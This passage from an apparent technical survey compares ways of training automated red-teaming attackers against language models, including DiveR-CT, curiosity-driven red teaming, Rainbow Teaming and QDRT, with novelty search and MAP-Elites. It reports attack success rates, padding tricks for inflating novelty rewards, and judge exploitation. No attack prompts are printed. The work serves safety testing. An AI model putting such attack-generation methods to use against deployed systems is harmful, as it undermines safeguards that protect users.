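To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted the weight on the judge's score in curiosity-driven red teaming until its success rate roughly matched DiveR-CT's. The table shows averages over three runs, with standard errors for the success rate and the semantic Vendi score. Higher numbers in the last four columns mean more variety.

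| Method | Success rate | SelfBLEU diversity | Vendi score, wording | Vendi score, meaning | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.885 ± 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.010 ± 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven, judge weight 1 | 0.868 ± 0.013 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.076 ± 0.012 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 ± 0.007 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.110 ± 0.011 | 0.378 |
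| Curiosity-driven, judge weight 0.4 | 0.692 ± 0.028 | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity-driven, judge weight 0.3 | 0.444 ± 0.055 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.083 ± 0.017 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 ± 0.003 | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.128 ± 0.005 | 0.402 |

DiveR-CT scores higher on every measure of variety at each level of success. Its gains in the Vendi score for meaning are two to three times their standard errors, while its gains in average distance are about the same size as theirs. Its success rates also stayed close to the chosen thresholds, which makes the method easier to control.

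Most of DiveR-CT's gain seems to come from its thresholds rather than its use of nearest neighbours. When Zhao and colleagues gave DiveR-CT the whole-archive mean that curiosity-driven red teaming uses, its Vendi score for meaning was 0.117, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity-driven attacker at the same success rate of 69%. When both methods used 16 neighbours, DiveR-CT scored 0.128 and the curiosity-driven attacker scored 0.102, at a success rate of about 48%. Both differences are more than three times their standard errors.

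DiveR-CT's advantage doesn't appear on every measure. At a success rate of about 69%, 34% of the word pairs in each method's attacks were distinct. For sequences of three words, the curiosity-driven attacker did slightly better, with 67% against DiveR-CT's 65%. DiveR-CT had a clear lead on this measure only at the highest success rate.

Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests that did not depend on diversity scores. In the first, they rescored the attacks with a second toxicity classifier that was not used in training. More of DiveR-CT's successful attacks still counted as successes, which suggests that its attacker had learned fewer quirks of the original classifier. In the second, they trained the target to refuse the attacks each method had found, then tested it on three separate sets of attacks. Training on DiveR-CT's attacks made the target most resistant, followed by training on the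 curiosity-driven attacks and then on those from plain reinforcement learning.

With its default reward weights, the curiosity-driven attacker had a much lower success rate against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models with safety training. The additive example would predict this drop for a harder target. DiveR-CT had a higher success rate and more varied attacks. However, Zhao and colleagues did not retune the curiosity-driven attacker's weights for these targets. The result therefore shows that fixed weights transfer poorly, but not how well an additive reward could do with better weights.

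The success rates here are also doubtful because the classifier scored some refusals as toxic, as happened in Hong and colleagues' experiments with a Llama 2 model. One refusal to define an insult scored 0.79 for toxicity.

### Novelty without new attacks

An attacker can also keep succeeding and collect novelty rewards for changes that make no real difference, most easily by padding. Suppose it copies a ten-word attack from the archive. All nine word pairs are old, but adding ten random words creates ten new pairs and lowers the share of old pairs from 100% to 47%. The extra words also change the text's embedding, although the part that works is the same.

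Beutel and colleagues noticed this behaviour and added a length penalty. Attacks below a minimum length lose nothing, and the penalty stops growing beyond a maximum length. They also wanted to favour short, simple attacks because ordinary users are more likely to stumble on them. The penalty can at most halve the reward, because they wanted to keep all the factors well above zero. Even at the maximum penalty, padding that raises the novelty factor from 0.4 to 0.9 would therefore increase the attacker's reward by about 12%.

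Gibberish is harder to limit by length. Hong and colleagues' basic reward has no term for readability, but the version that Zhao and colleagues describe penalizes gibberish, using a classifier that sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text. DiveR-CT turns this penalty into a limit, so the attacker gains little by making readable text more readable. Replacing the limit with an ordinary readability reward made almost no difference. The success rate was 68% instead of 69%, and the Vendi score for meaning was 0.120 instead of 0.123, well within the errors.

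Neither approach guarantees natural attacks. Some of DiveR-CT's published examples are barely coherent, and half of the ten examples against its main target ask for humour or satire. Zhao and colleagues compared word pairs in the attacks with those in a manually curated set of harmful questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.031 for DiveR-CT and 0.012 for the curiosity-driven attacker at a similar success rate. The untrained attacker reached 0.106, although only 0.1% of its attacks succeeded. Training moved both attackers away from the kinds of questions people ask, but it moved DiveR-CT less.

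Rewording is the hardest form to detect because each text can be fluent, short and successful. *PIPETTE* tested this by estimating how well the attackers' output covered a family of attacks absent from their training. Coverage levelled off during training for the reinforcement learning methods in the study, even though their objectives rewarded diversity.

People who read the attacks often find less variety than the measurements suggest, as Beutel and colleagues did with their curiosity-driven baseline. NVIDIA researchers expected their diversity reward to produce more creative attacks, but *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that when they inspected the attacks, they could not identify any features the reward had added. Both readings were informal, and neither group reports a blind comparison of attacks from different methods.

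As a remedy, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend measuring diversity by strategy or meaning, or telling the attacker which strategy to use. The NVIDIA team used the second approach. Each of their 36,220 training prompts gave the attacker a general goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way to disguise the request. The trained attacker tended to follow these suggestions, so its attacks varied with the prompts. The team saw little exploitation of the judge, whereas earlier experiments with a single goal had produced simpler attacks and more exploitation. However, this variety is limited to what the prompts contain, and the attacker has no particular incentive to explore beyond them.

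### Forgetting a promising area

An attacker may also abandon a kind of attack before finding all its useful variations. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in game-playing programs and calls it detachment. The paper starts from the premise that a learner uses up novelty as it explores.

A program that starts between two mazes illustrates detachment. It explores half of the western maze, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. By then, further training has overwritten what it learned about the west, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The other half of the western maze still offers plenty of novelty, but to reach it the program would have to cross the half it has already explored, where little reward remains to guide it.

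One remedy is to restore the novelty of old areas over time to encourage the program to return, but it could then repeat the same cycle indefinitely. Another is to preserve its experience of the western maze in a replay buffer, but the buffer would have to be very large, which makes training less stable. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) likewise attributes detachment to distant rewards combined with forgetting.

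Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the program has reached and the actions that led there. It picks a place from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has seldom visited. It then returns there without exploring on the way and tries random actions. It adds new places to the archive and replaces the route to a known place when it finds a better one. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points without any special knowledge of the game, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier methods based on novelty rewards.

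These results do not measure how much damage detachment does, because Go-Explore also addresses a second problem called derailment. Random variation in a program's actions may take it off course before it can get back to a promising place. In a later robotics experiment, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, compared Go-Explore with a learner whose novelty reward was based on visit counts. That learner found no task reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, but the researchers attribute its failure mainly to derailment.

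The idea carries over only partly to written attacks. A language model can write any text directly, without passing through an area that gives no rewards. But it has to write a kind of text fairly often to find its rarer variations. Suppose one attack in a hundred of a certain kind contains a useful variation. If 60% of the attacker's output is of that kind, a batch of 256 contains about 1.5 examples of the variation on average. If the attacker moves on to other kinds and the share drops to 0.5%, the variation appears about once in 78 batches. The attacker then almost never earns the novelty reward for that variation, even though the reward may still be high.

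Forgetting also matters less when the purpose is to collect attacks. The archive still contains every attack that the attacker wrote before moving on, so it lacks only the variations the attacker had not yet tried. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that the main product of red teaming is the data. They measured diversity over attacks from the whole run, so an attacker that learned and forgot ten kinds of attack in turn could score as well as one that could still write all ten. Detecting detachment would require sampling the attacker at the end of training and checking which of its earlier successes it can still produce.

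Returning to an old attack is easy with text, since a system can put it in the attacker's prompt and ask for a variation. Testing AI agents is more like playing a game, because agents reach a situation through a series of actions. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) adapts Go-Explore to test such agents. The algorithm restores a saved snapshot of the environment, varies the actions that led to it, and archives any new state that results.

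### A collapse without a growing archive

Sometimes an attacker with a novelty reward stops succeeding altogether. In one example from the NVIDIA team's April 2026 experiments, a growing archive could not have been the cause. The team first had the untrained attacker, Qwen3-8B, write a set of reference attacks. During training with GRPO, they gave a higher reward to attacks with a lower average similarity to this set. The set never changed, so a given attack earned the same novelty reward throughout training, however often the attacker repeated it.

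They tried the reward in two configurations.

| | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12b-it |
| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12b-it |
| Passes through the training prompts | 1 | 3 |
| Success on the training goals | Slightly lower | Extremely low |
| Success on new goals | Higher | Not reported |
| Variety of successful attacks | Higher | Not reported |

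In the first configuration, the successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. The second configuration had been the team's best without the diversity reward, but exploration collapsed when they added it. The researchers call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that further tuning might prevent it. The configurations differ in the target, the judge and the length of training, and each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear which difference mattered or whether a repeat run would also collapse.

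One possible cause is the balance between the rewards. The paper describes these runs as giving 0.2 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for badly formatted output, with equal weights on this reward and the diversity reward. With those numbers, text that fails gets a higher total reward than an attack that always succeeds if the failing text's average similarity to the reference set is lower by more than 0.2. However, the first configuration had the same rewards and did not collapse. The 0.2 may also be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives the reward for success in the best configuration as 1.0.

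The team used groups of only five attacks, which could have made a decline worse. The untrained attacker succeeded about 34% of the time on the training goals, so about one group in eight would contain no success. If the rate drops to 10%, nearly 60% of groups contain none. In those groups, novelty and formatting alone determine which attacks become more likely, so the attacker can drift further from attacks that work. This would explain how a small decline becomes a collapse, but not why the decline began in only one configuration.

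### Testing the remedies on the same code

Differences in code can affect results as much as differences in method, so the RedRFT benchmark by Zheng and colleagues runs five methods on the same code. Plain PPO has no novelty reward, and a second method rewards varied replies from the target. The other three are curiosity-driven red teaming, DiveR-CT and CALM, which rewards novelty after every token instead of only at the end of an attack. The tests used the film-review and instruction tasks, with three runs per setting. The evaluation ignored attacks that a classifier marked as gibberish.

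The methods with constraints balanced toxicity and readability better than plain PPO and curiosity-driven red teaming did. This is evidence for constraining gibberish, but little evidence about a threshold for success, because the benchmark's version of DiveR-CT maximises toxicity and constrains only gibberish. DiveR-CT also differs from curiosity-driven red teaming in using nearest neighbours, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, where only the treatment of gibberish changed, the constraint made almost no difference.

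CALM performed about as well as the methods that reward complete attacks. It found high-scoring attacks sooner than DiveR-CT, but its attacks were less varied. Zheng and colleagues' own density-based reward clearly led only on the film reviews. None of the five original methods scored above 0.5 on the benchmark's combined measure of toxicity and diversity. The researchers take this as a sign that the methods could improve a lot, although the measure has no obvious maximum.

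The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues also raises doubts about the self-adjusting weight. They found that the usual update depends heavily on its learning rate, and that a poor choice makes the weight swing widely and training unstable. Their replacement responds only to whether the attacker has broken the limit, not by how much, and it kept the weight steadier and reduced gibberish. Zhao and colleagues, however, welcomed the swings in their runs. The two findings may be compatible, since the benchmark's weight controlled gibberish, while the largest swings in DiveR-CT involved success. The attacker may explore more during a temporary fall in success, but a temporary rise in gibberish probably just wastes attempts.

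Collecting 256 attacks before each round of training also generally worked better than collecting 32 or 64, presumably because a larger sample reflects the attacker's behavior more reliably.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that effective training needs both the KL penalty and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Their results for curiosity-driven red teaming only partly support this. Removing the KL penalty alone left the score about the same, while removing both made it much worse. LoRA may already limit how far the attacker can move from its starting point, making the KL penalty less necessary.

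*PISmith* (2026), a study of attacks on defences against prompt injection, argues that the KL penalty can hold the attacker back. It separates the penalty into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part of the penalty is the attacker's negative entropy, so reducing it encourages varied output. The second part, the cross-entropy, pulls the attacker towards a general-purpose model that has no information about effective attacks. *PISmith* therefore keeps the entropy bonus and drops the cross-entropy.

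Whether to keep the KL penalty probably depends on the target. GPT-2, the model behind the targets in RedRFT, has few defences, so an attacker can succeed without moving far from ordinary text. A well-defended system may require attacks that the reference model would almost never write. Removing the KL penalty makes those attacks easier to find, but it also removes a safeguard against gibberish, and that safeguard matters more when the attacker is rewarded for unusual text.

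## Comparison with novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve programs by copying, varying and selecting them, rewarded distance from an archive years before red teamers did. The reward in their algorithms also changes as the archive grows, but these algorithms keep many solutions at once, and some build new solutions from the archive.

### Novelty search

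Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, and *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) gives their full account. They wanted to avoid deception, in which rewarding progress towards a goal causes a search to get stuck short of it. In a maze, the corridor that ends closest to the goal may be a dead end, so a robot rewarded for closeness learns to stop there. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards only behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour.

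The algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, which in the maze experiments were small neural networks that each steered a robot. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run each network and describe its behaviour with a few numbers. For the maze robot, these were the coordinates of the place where it finished.
2. Calculate each behaviour's novelty from its nearest neighbours in the population and the archive.
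3. Add a behaviour to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Select the networks with the highest novelty and copy them with random changes to make new ones.

In novelty search, a behaviour's novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours. DiveR-CT uses the same average but measures distance between text embeddings instead of behaviours. The neighbours in novelty search can include members of the current population, so duplicates lower each other's novelty immediately.

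Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with random selection and with a version of the same algorithm that selects for closeness to the goal, in 40 runs each. On the easier of two mazes, novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average to find a solution, while selection for closeness took about 56,000. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, selection for closeness in three, and random selection in four.

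The maze helped novelty search by limiting what a robot could do. Many different networks steer the robot to the same place, and they all count as one behaviour. Most novelty rewards in red teaming measure the text of the attack, which corresponds to the network rather than the robot's final position. A thousand rewordings that exploit one fault would count as one behaviour if behaviour were described by how the target failed, but they can have a thousand different embeddings. Text also has no such limit, since an attacker can always write another string of words that nobody has tried. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large.

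### What selection by rank removes

Many evolutionary algorithms select by rank, so only the order of the scores matters. Drift in level or scale does not change that order, so an algorithm that keeps the best two of three solutions still keeps the same two. Drift in ranking can change which two it keeps. If the archive fills with solutions similar to the most novel one, that solution may fall to last place, and the algorithm then drops it.

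As with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the price is that a trivial lead can count as much as a large one.

Ranking also removes drift in scale only if the algorithm ranks novelty separately from success. Suppose one attack has a success score of 1 and a novelty of 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. The second has the higher total, 1.3 against 1.2. If both novelties halve, the first has the higher total, 1.1 against 0.9, even though the order of novelty has not changed.

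Drift in ranking drives novelty search and causes less trouble there than in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm has no critic whose predictions could become outdated and does not need to settle on one best policy. But the population can still wander. Mouret and Clune describe cycling, in which a population leaves one region for another and later returns. They say that an archive limits cycling without eliminating it, and that the search is hard to predict because sparse regions can become crowded and crowded ones relatively sparse.

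### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's alternative, MAP-Elites, is a quality-diversity algorithm, meaning it keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. A search for fast robots might sort designs by height and weight. Each cell would then hold the fastest robot found so far within its range of heights and weights.

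The algorithm first places some random solutions in the grid. It then picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's performance and features. The copy enters the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy performs better than the occupant, which the algorithm then discards. If $P_t(c)$ is the best performance in an occupied cell $c$ after $t$ steps, a new solution $x$ that belongs in that cell changes it to

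$$P_{t+1}(c) = \max\big(P_t(c),\, f(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the performance of $x$. The standard for a cell can only rise. A solution that would have entered early in the search may fail to enter later, but its own score stays the same, and only a solution of the same kind can keep it out. If the measurements are exact, the order in which solutions arrive does not affect the final standard in each cell. With a novelty reward, the order does matter.

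Because the score needed to take a cell never falls, the archive also keeps attacks that passed by luck. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge tests each attack once, and ten attacks for the same cell each work 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them passes and takes the cell with a perfect score is 65%. An attack that works 90% of the time can then at best tie that score.

The archive in MAP-Elites also supplies the parents of new solutions. With 100 filled cells, each solution has a 1% chance of being the next parent, however long ago it entered. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may have an equally large archive, but in most designs the archive is used only to lower its rewards. The attacker's skill is stored in one set of weights that later training changes, so it can lose a promising kind of attack through detachment. But a trained attacker learns which changes work,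 unlike the basic version of MAP-Elites, which changes solutions at random.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that recognise patterns, using a 512 by 512 grid whose axes were connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, it filled more cells, and with better networks, than random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm, or a version of novelty search in which solutions compete with their neighbours. It also found the best single network. The researchers traced the ancestry of four of the final networks and found that the lineages often crossed large parts of the grid, so networks of one kind had evolved from networks of another. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

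### Following a gradient towards novelty

An algorithm can also keep its skill in network weights, as an attacker does, and adjust them to increase novelty. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), at Uber AI Labs, did this in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An evolution strategy makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Their first method, NS-ES, uses novelty as the score:

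$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N(\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i,\, A)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon_i$ for a random change, $\sigma$ for its size, $n$ for the number of copies and $\alpha$ for the step size. $N$ is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours in the archive $A$.

The archive stays fixed while the algorithm scores the copies, and then gains one entry, the behaviour of the updated network. In the walking experiments, each update used 10,000 copies. After 600 updates, the archive held about 600 entries, whereas storing every copy would have produced six million. The reward therefore changes slowly compared with learning. A network that kept finishing in the same place would need ten updates to fill its set of neighbours with its own behaviour.

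Conti and colleagues also trained several networks side by side with a shared archive, using five networks for walking and three for video games. At each step, the algorithm picked one network to update, favouring those with high novelty. Separate networks can specialise, so learning one skill doesn't have to overwrite another.

Two further methods, NSR-ES and NSRA-ES, also use the task reward. NSR-ES ranks the copies separately by reward and by novelty and averages the two rankings, which avoids the problem of ranking a sum of the two. NSRA-ES adjusts the balance between reward and novelty as it runs. It starts with all the weight on reward, moves 0.05 to novelty after every 50 updates without a new best reward, and moves 0.05 back when it finds a new best.

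The first task was to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, with its final position as the behaviour description. One version rewarded walking in any direction. The other rewarded distance in one direction but placed a three-sided enclosure in the way. The table shows the median reward over ten runs. The two rows use different rewards, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Reward only | NS-ES, novelty only | NSR-ES, equal weights | NSRA-ES, adaptive weights |
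|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in any direction | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Walking past the enclosure | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

When trained on reward alone, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. With NSRA-ES, it also walked in at first, but escaped as the weight on novelty grew. Without the enclosure, novelty lowered the reward earned with NS-ES and NSR-ES, but NSRA-ES did about as well as the reward-only method.

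The Atari experiments covered 12 games, with five runs each, and used the contents of the game's memory at every time step as the behaviour description. NSRA-ES had a higher median score than the reward-only method on eight games and tied on two. One tie was *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface for air. The reward-only method never learned to surface and scored 960, while NSR-ES scored 2,329.7. NSRA-ES also scored 960, because the training run had only 200 updates, too few for the weight on reward to fall below 0.8. When the researchers allowed the weight to change every ten updates, NSRA-ES matched NSR-ES. No version scored any points in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

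The adaptive rule would need to be changed to suit an attacker. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an attacker that reached it could never set another record. The rule would keep moving weight from success to novelty, and after another 1,000 updates success would have no weight. A minimum weight on success would prevent this, as would a threshold like the one in DiveR-CT.

### Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming

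*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applies MAP-Elites to red teaming. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

At each step, the system picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model with fixed weights rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and then its style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the system discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. The system stores whichever prompt drew the less safe reply in the cell.

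Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because many prompts can reach the top of a fixed scale, after which the grid stops improving. They repeat each comparison and swap the order of the replies to reduce errors. But the judge can still be wrong, so a worse prompt may replace a better one in a cell, which cannot happen in MAP-Elites with exact scores.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures count only the prompts that won each of the grid's 100 cells, on average against around 20 candidates, whereas an attacker's success rate counts every prompt it writes.

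The stored prompts did help as parents. Success was lower when the system wrote every prompt from scratch or could rewrite a prompt only for the same cell. In a separate test, the system searched for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. Reusing stored questions filled 97% of the grid, while writing from scratch filled 90%.

Han, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) added a memory to this design in *Ruby Teaming*, which gives the rewriting model cues from earlier attempts. They report a success rate of 74%, compared with a baseline 20% lower, and gains of 6% and 3% on two measures of how evenly the prompts spread across categories. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the limit of one prompt per cell, which discards any second way of attacking in the same category and style.

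### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming

Rainbow Teaming produces a set of prompts but no trained attacker. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined the grid with reinforcement learning in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT). Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. The system gives the attacker a cell, and the attacker writes a prompt $x$ for that category $c$ and style $s$. Its reward is

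$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the target's reply and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's toxicity score. The other two factors are the probabilities that labelling models assign to the requested category and style. An attack with a toxicity score of 0.9, a category probability of 0.8 and a style probability of 0.5 earns 0.36. If the attacker sends the same text when the system has requested another style, to which the labelling model gives a probability of 0.05, it earns only 0.036.

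This reward does not depend on the archive, so it does not drift if the target and labelling models are fixed. The requests push the attacker to vary its attacks because they keep covering the whole grid. A bonus for only the first success in each cell would disappear after that success, and nothing would then reward the attacker for staying able to attack in that way. Under QDRT, the attacker is still rewarded for old cells because the system keeps requesting them.

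The archive supplies training examples. Each cell holds several attacks, and when it is full, a new attack can replace the least toxic one. About half of the training steps use new attacks and half use stored ones, with more toxic attacks appearing more often. Unlike stored novelty scores, stored toxicity scores stay valid because the reward is fixed.

QDRT also trains four attackers, each based on GPT-2, and divides the styles among them. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the unassigned style it writes most often. QDRT trains the attackers with GFlowNets, a method that aims to produce attacks in proportion to their rewards.

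Wang and colleagues measured the share of cells filled and the QD score, which adds up the toxicity of the best attack in each cell and has a maximum of 154. The table shows average QD scores, with the share of cells filled in brackets. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method. The supervised attacker learned from examples to write prompts for a requested cell, without reinforcement learning.

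| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| Supervised attacker | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

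On average, QDRT scores 26% higher than GFlowNets, almost entirely because it fills more cells. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives average toxicities of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 for QDRT, and 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for GFlowNets. Telling the attacker which cell to aim for seems to account for much of the coverage, since the supervised attacker already fills slightly more cells than GFlowNets. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues found that training several attackers, storing attacks by cell and rewarding attacks that land in the requested cell each helped.

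The comparison with the two evolutionary methods, Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming, is less fair because they started from the raw dataset, which scored 6.6 against Llama, while the trained attackers learned from an improved dataset that scored 29.6. The results also do not include a comparison between QDRT and a novelty reward of the kind used in curiosity-driven red teaming or DiveR-CT.

*EliteReplay* (2026) also trains a model on examples from a MAP-Elites archive, but for ordinary problem-solving. Eight rounds of mutation increased the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. Pairs of solutions from this archive used different strategies 66% of the time, compared with 46% for an archive built by repeated sampling with the same number of attempts. Giving the stored examples more weight in training slightly lowered the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 128 attempts per question,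 it solved 73% to 75% at every weight tested.

### What a grid can miss

People have to choose the categories before the search begins. Each new feature also multiplies the number of cells, so adding a third feature with ten values to Rainbow Teaming's grid would turn 100 cells into 1,000. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) sorts attacks by strategy and encoding, which narrows the search space but gives categories that people can understand.

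QDRT's labelling model must assign every attack to one of 11 styles, even if the attack uses a trick that fits none of them. If the attack's cell is full of more toxic attacks, the system discards the new one. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which searches a five-by-five grid for ways to fool models that grade reasoning, warns that such a grid does not cover everything a person could write.

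The opposite error is also possible: one trick can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues found this when they removed the filter that discards near-copies of a parent. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average word overlap among the stored prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because effective prompts had spread across the grid with few changes. Every cell can be full with or without the filter, so the share of cells filled does not measure how much the prompts differ.

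Coverage can also come from labelling errors. Suppose an attacker writes 5,000 successful attacks, all in one style but spread over QDRT's 14 risk categories. If the labelling model gets the style wrong 5% of the time, and each error is equally likely to land in any of the 140 cells for other styles, 250 attacks would be put in the wrong cells. About 85% of the grid would then appear filled.

Wang and colleagues tested this dependence by having a different model relabel the styles. QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed well above those of GFlowNets, so its lead does not come only from the quirks of one labelling model. The researchers kept the original toxicity scores, however, so the test does not cover errors by the judge, which can be large. In one of Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, one classifier counted 66 successful attacks and another counted eight among the same 1,000 prompts.

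A full grid is weak evidence that few attacks remain undiscovered. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of their full archives, after which only 0.3% of the prompts from three others succeeded. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

Some designs avoid fixed categories, such as a list of styles. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species by how compatible their texts are, so new groups can form during the search. This brings back a problem with novelty rewards, because attacks with different texts may still work in the same way.

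### The methods compared

The table compares a typical novelty reward with the other methods. The "what drifts" entries list changes caused by the archive or the search itself, assuming the target and judge stay fixed.

| Method | What it stores | What it rewards | What drifts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty reward in reinforcement learning | Every attack, or only successes | Success and distance from the archive | The reward for each attack | One attacker and the attacks it wrote |
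| Novelty search | A population and an archive of novel behaviours | Distance from the nearest neighbours | The novelty of each behaviour | A solution that meets the goal, if one appears |
| NSR-ES and NSRA-ES | Several networks and one behaviour per update | Task reward and novelty, ranked separately | Novelty and, in NSRA-ES, the balance between the two | The network with the highest task reward |
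| MAP-Elites | The best solution in each cell | Filling an empty cell or beating its occupant | The standard for each cell, which only rises | The whole grid |
| Rainbow Teaming | One prompt per cell | Drawing a less safe reply than the stored prompt | The prompt to beat in each cell | A grid of prompts |
| QDRT | Several attacks per cell | Toxicity and a match with the requested cell | The stored examples and each attacker's styles, but not the reward | Several attackers and a grid of attacks |

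## Pruning and bounding the archive

A novelty archive has no built-in size limit, unlike a MAP-Elites archive, whose grid sets its maximum size before the search begins. In DiveR-CT, the archive grows to 512,000 attacks by the end of a run. Designers can prune an archive by removing, merging or refusing entries. Every pruning rule also changes the reward, because an attack's novelty depends on what the archive contains.

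### Reasons to limit an archive

One reason to prune or bound the archive is to limit the computation spent on comparisons. If each new attack is compared with all the earlier ones, the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of attacks, reaching about 130 billion over a run of 512,000 attacks. With embeddings, each comparison takes only a few hundred multiplications, so a graphics processor can do them all within minutes. Under the mean rule, the computation per attack stays constant if the system keeps only the mean embedding and the number of entries. Computation is a bigger concern for slower measures, such as word overlap.

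Near-duplicates are another reason to prune the archive, mainly when novelty is measured against the mean embedding. If 60% of the entries are versions of one attack, that attack largely determines the mean, and the attacker gets a high reward for almost anything that differs from that attack.

Entries also become obsolete if the target is trained during the run. An archived success may no longer work, and an archived failure may now succeed, but both still lower the novelty of similar attacks.

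### How deleting entries changes the reward

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, deleting an entry can raise an attack's novelty but never lower it. An old attack keeps a novelty of 0 as long as one copy remains in the archive. Deleting the last copy raises the attack's novelty to its distance from the nearest remaining entry.

Under the mean rule, deletion raises the novelty of some attacks and lowers that of others. If the system deletes $b$ of $N$ entries, and the deleted entries have the mean embedding $\bar v$, the novelty of an attack $u$ changes by

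$$\frac{b}{N-b}\,\big(u\cdot\bar v - u\cdot m\big)$$

where $m$ is the archive's mean embedding before the deletion. Novelty rises for attacks that resemble the deleted entries more than they resemble the archive as a whole, and falls for the rest.

Removing duplicates shows how much the rules differ. Suppose an archive holds 90 copies of a common attack, 10 copies of a rare one, and one copy each of 20 others. Any two different attacks have a similarity of 0.2. The table shows novelty before and after the system removes the duplicates.

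| Novelty rule | Common attack, before | Common attack, after | Rare attack, before | Rare attack, after | New kind of attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 16 nearest neighbours | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

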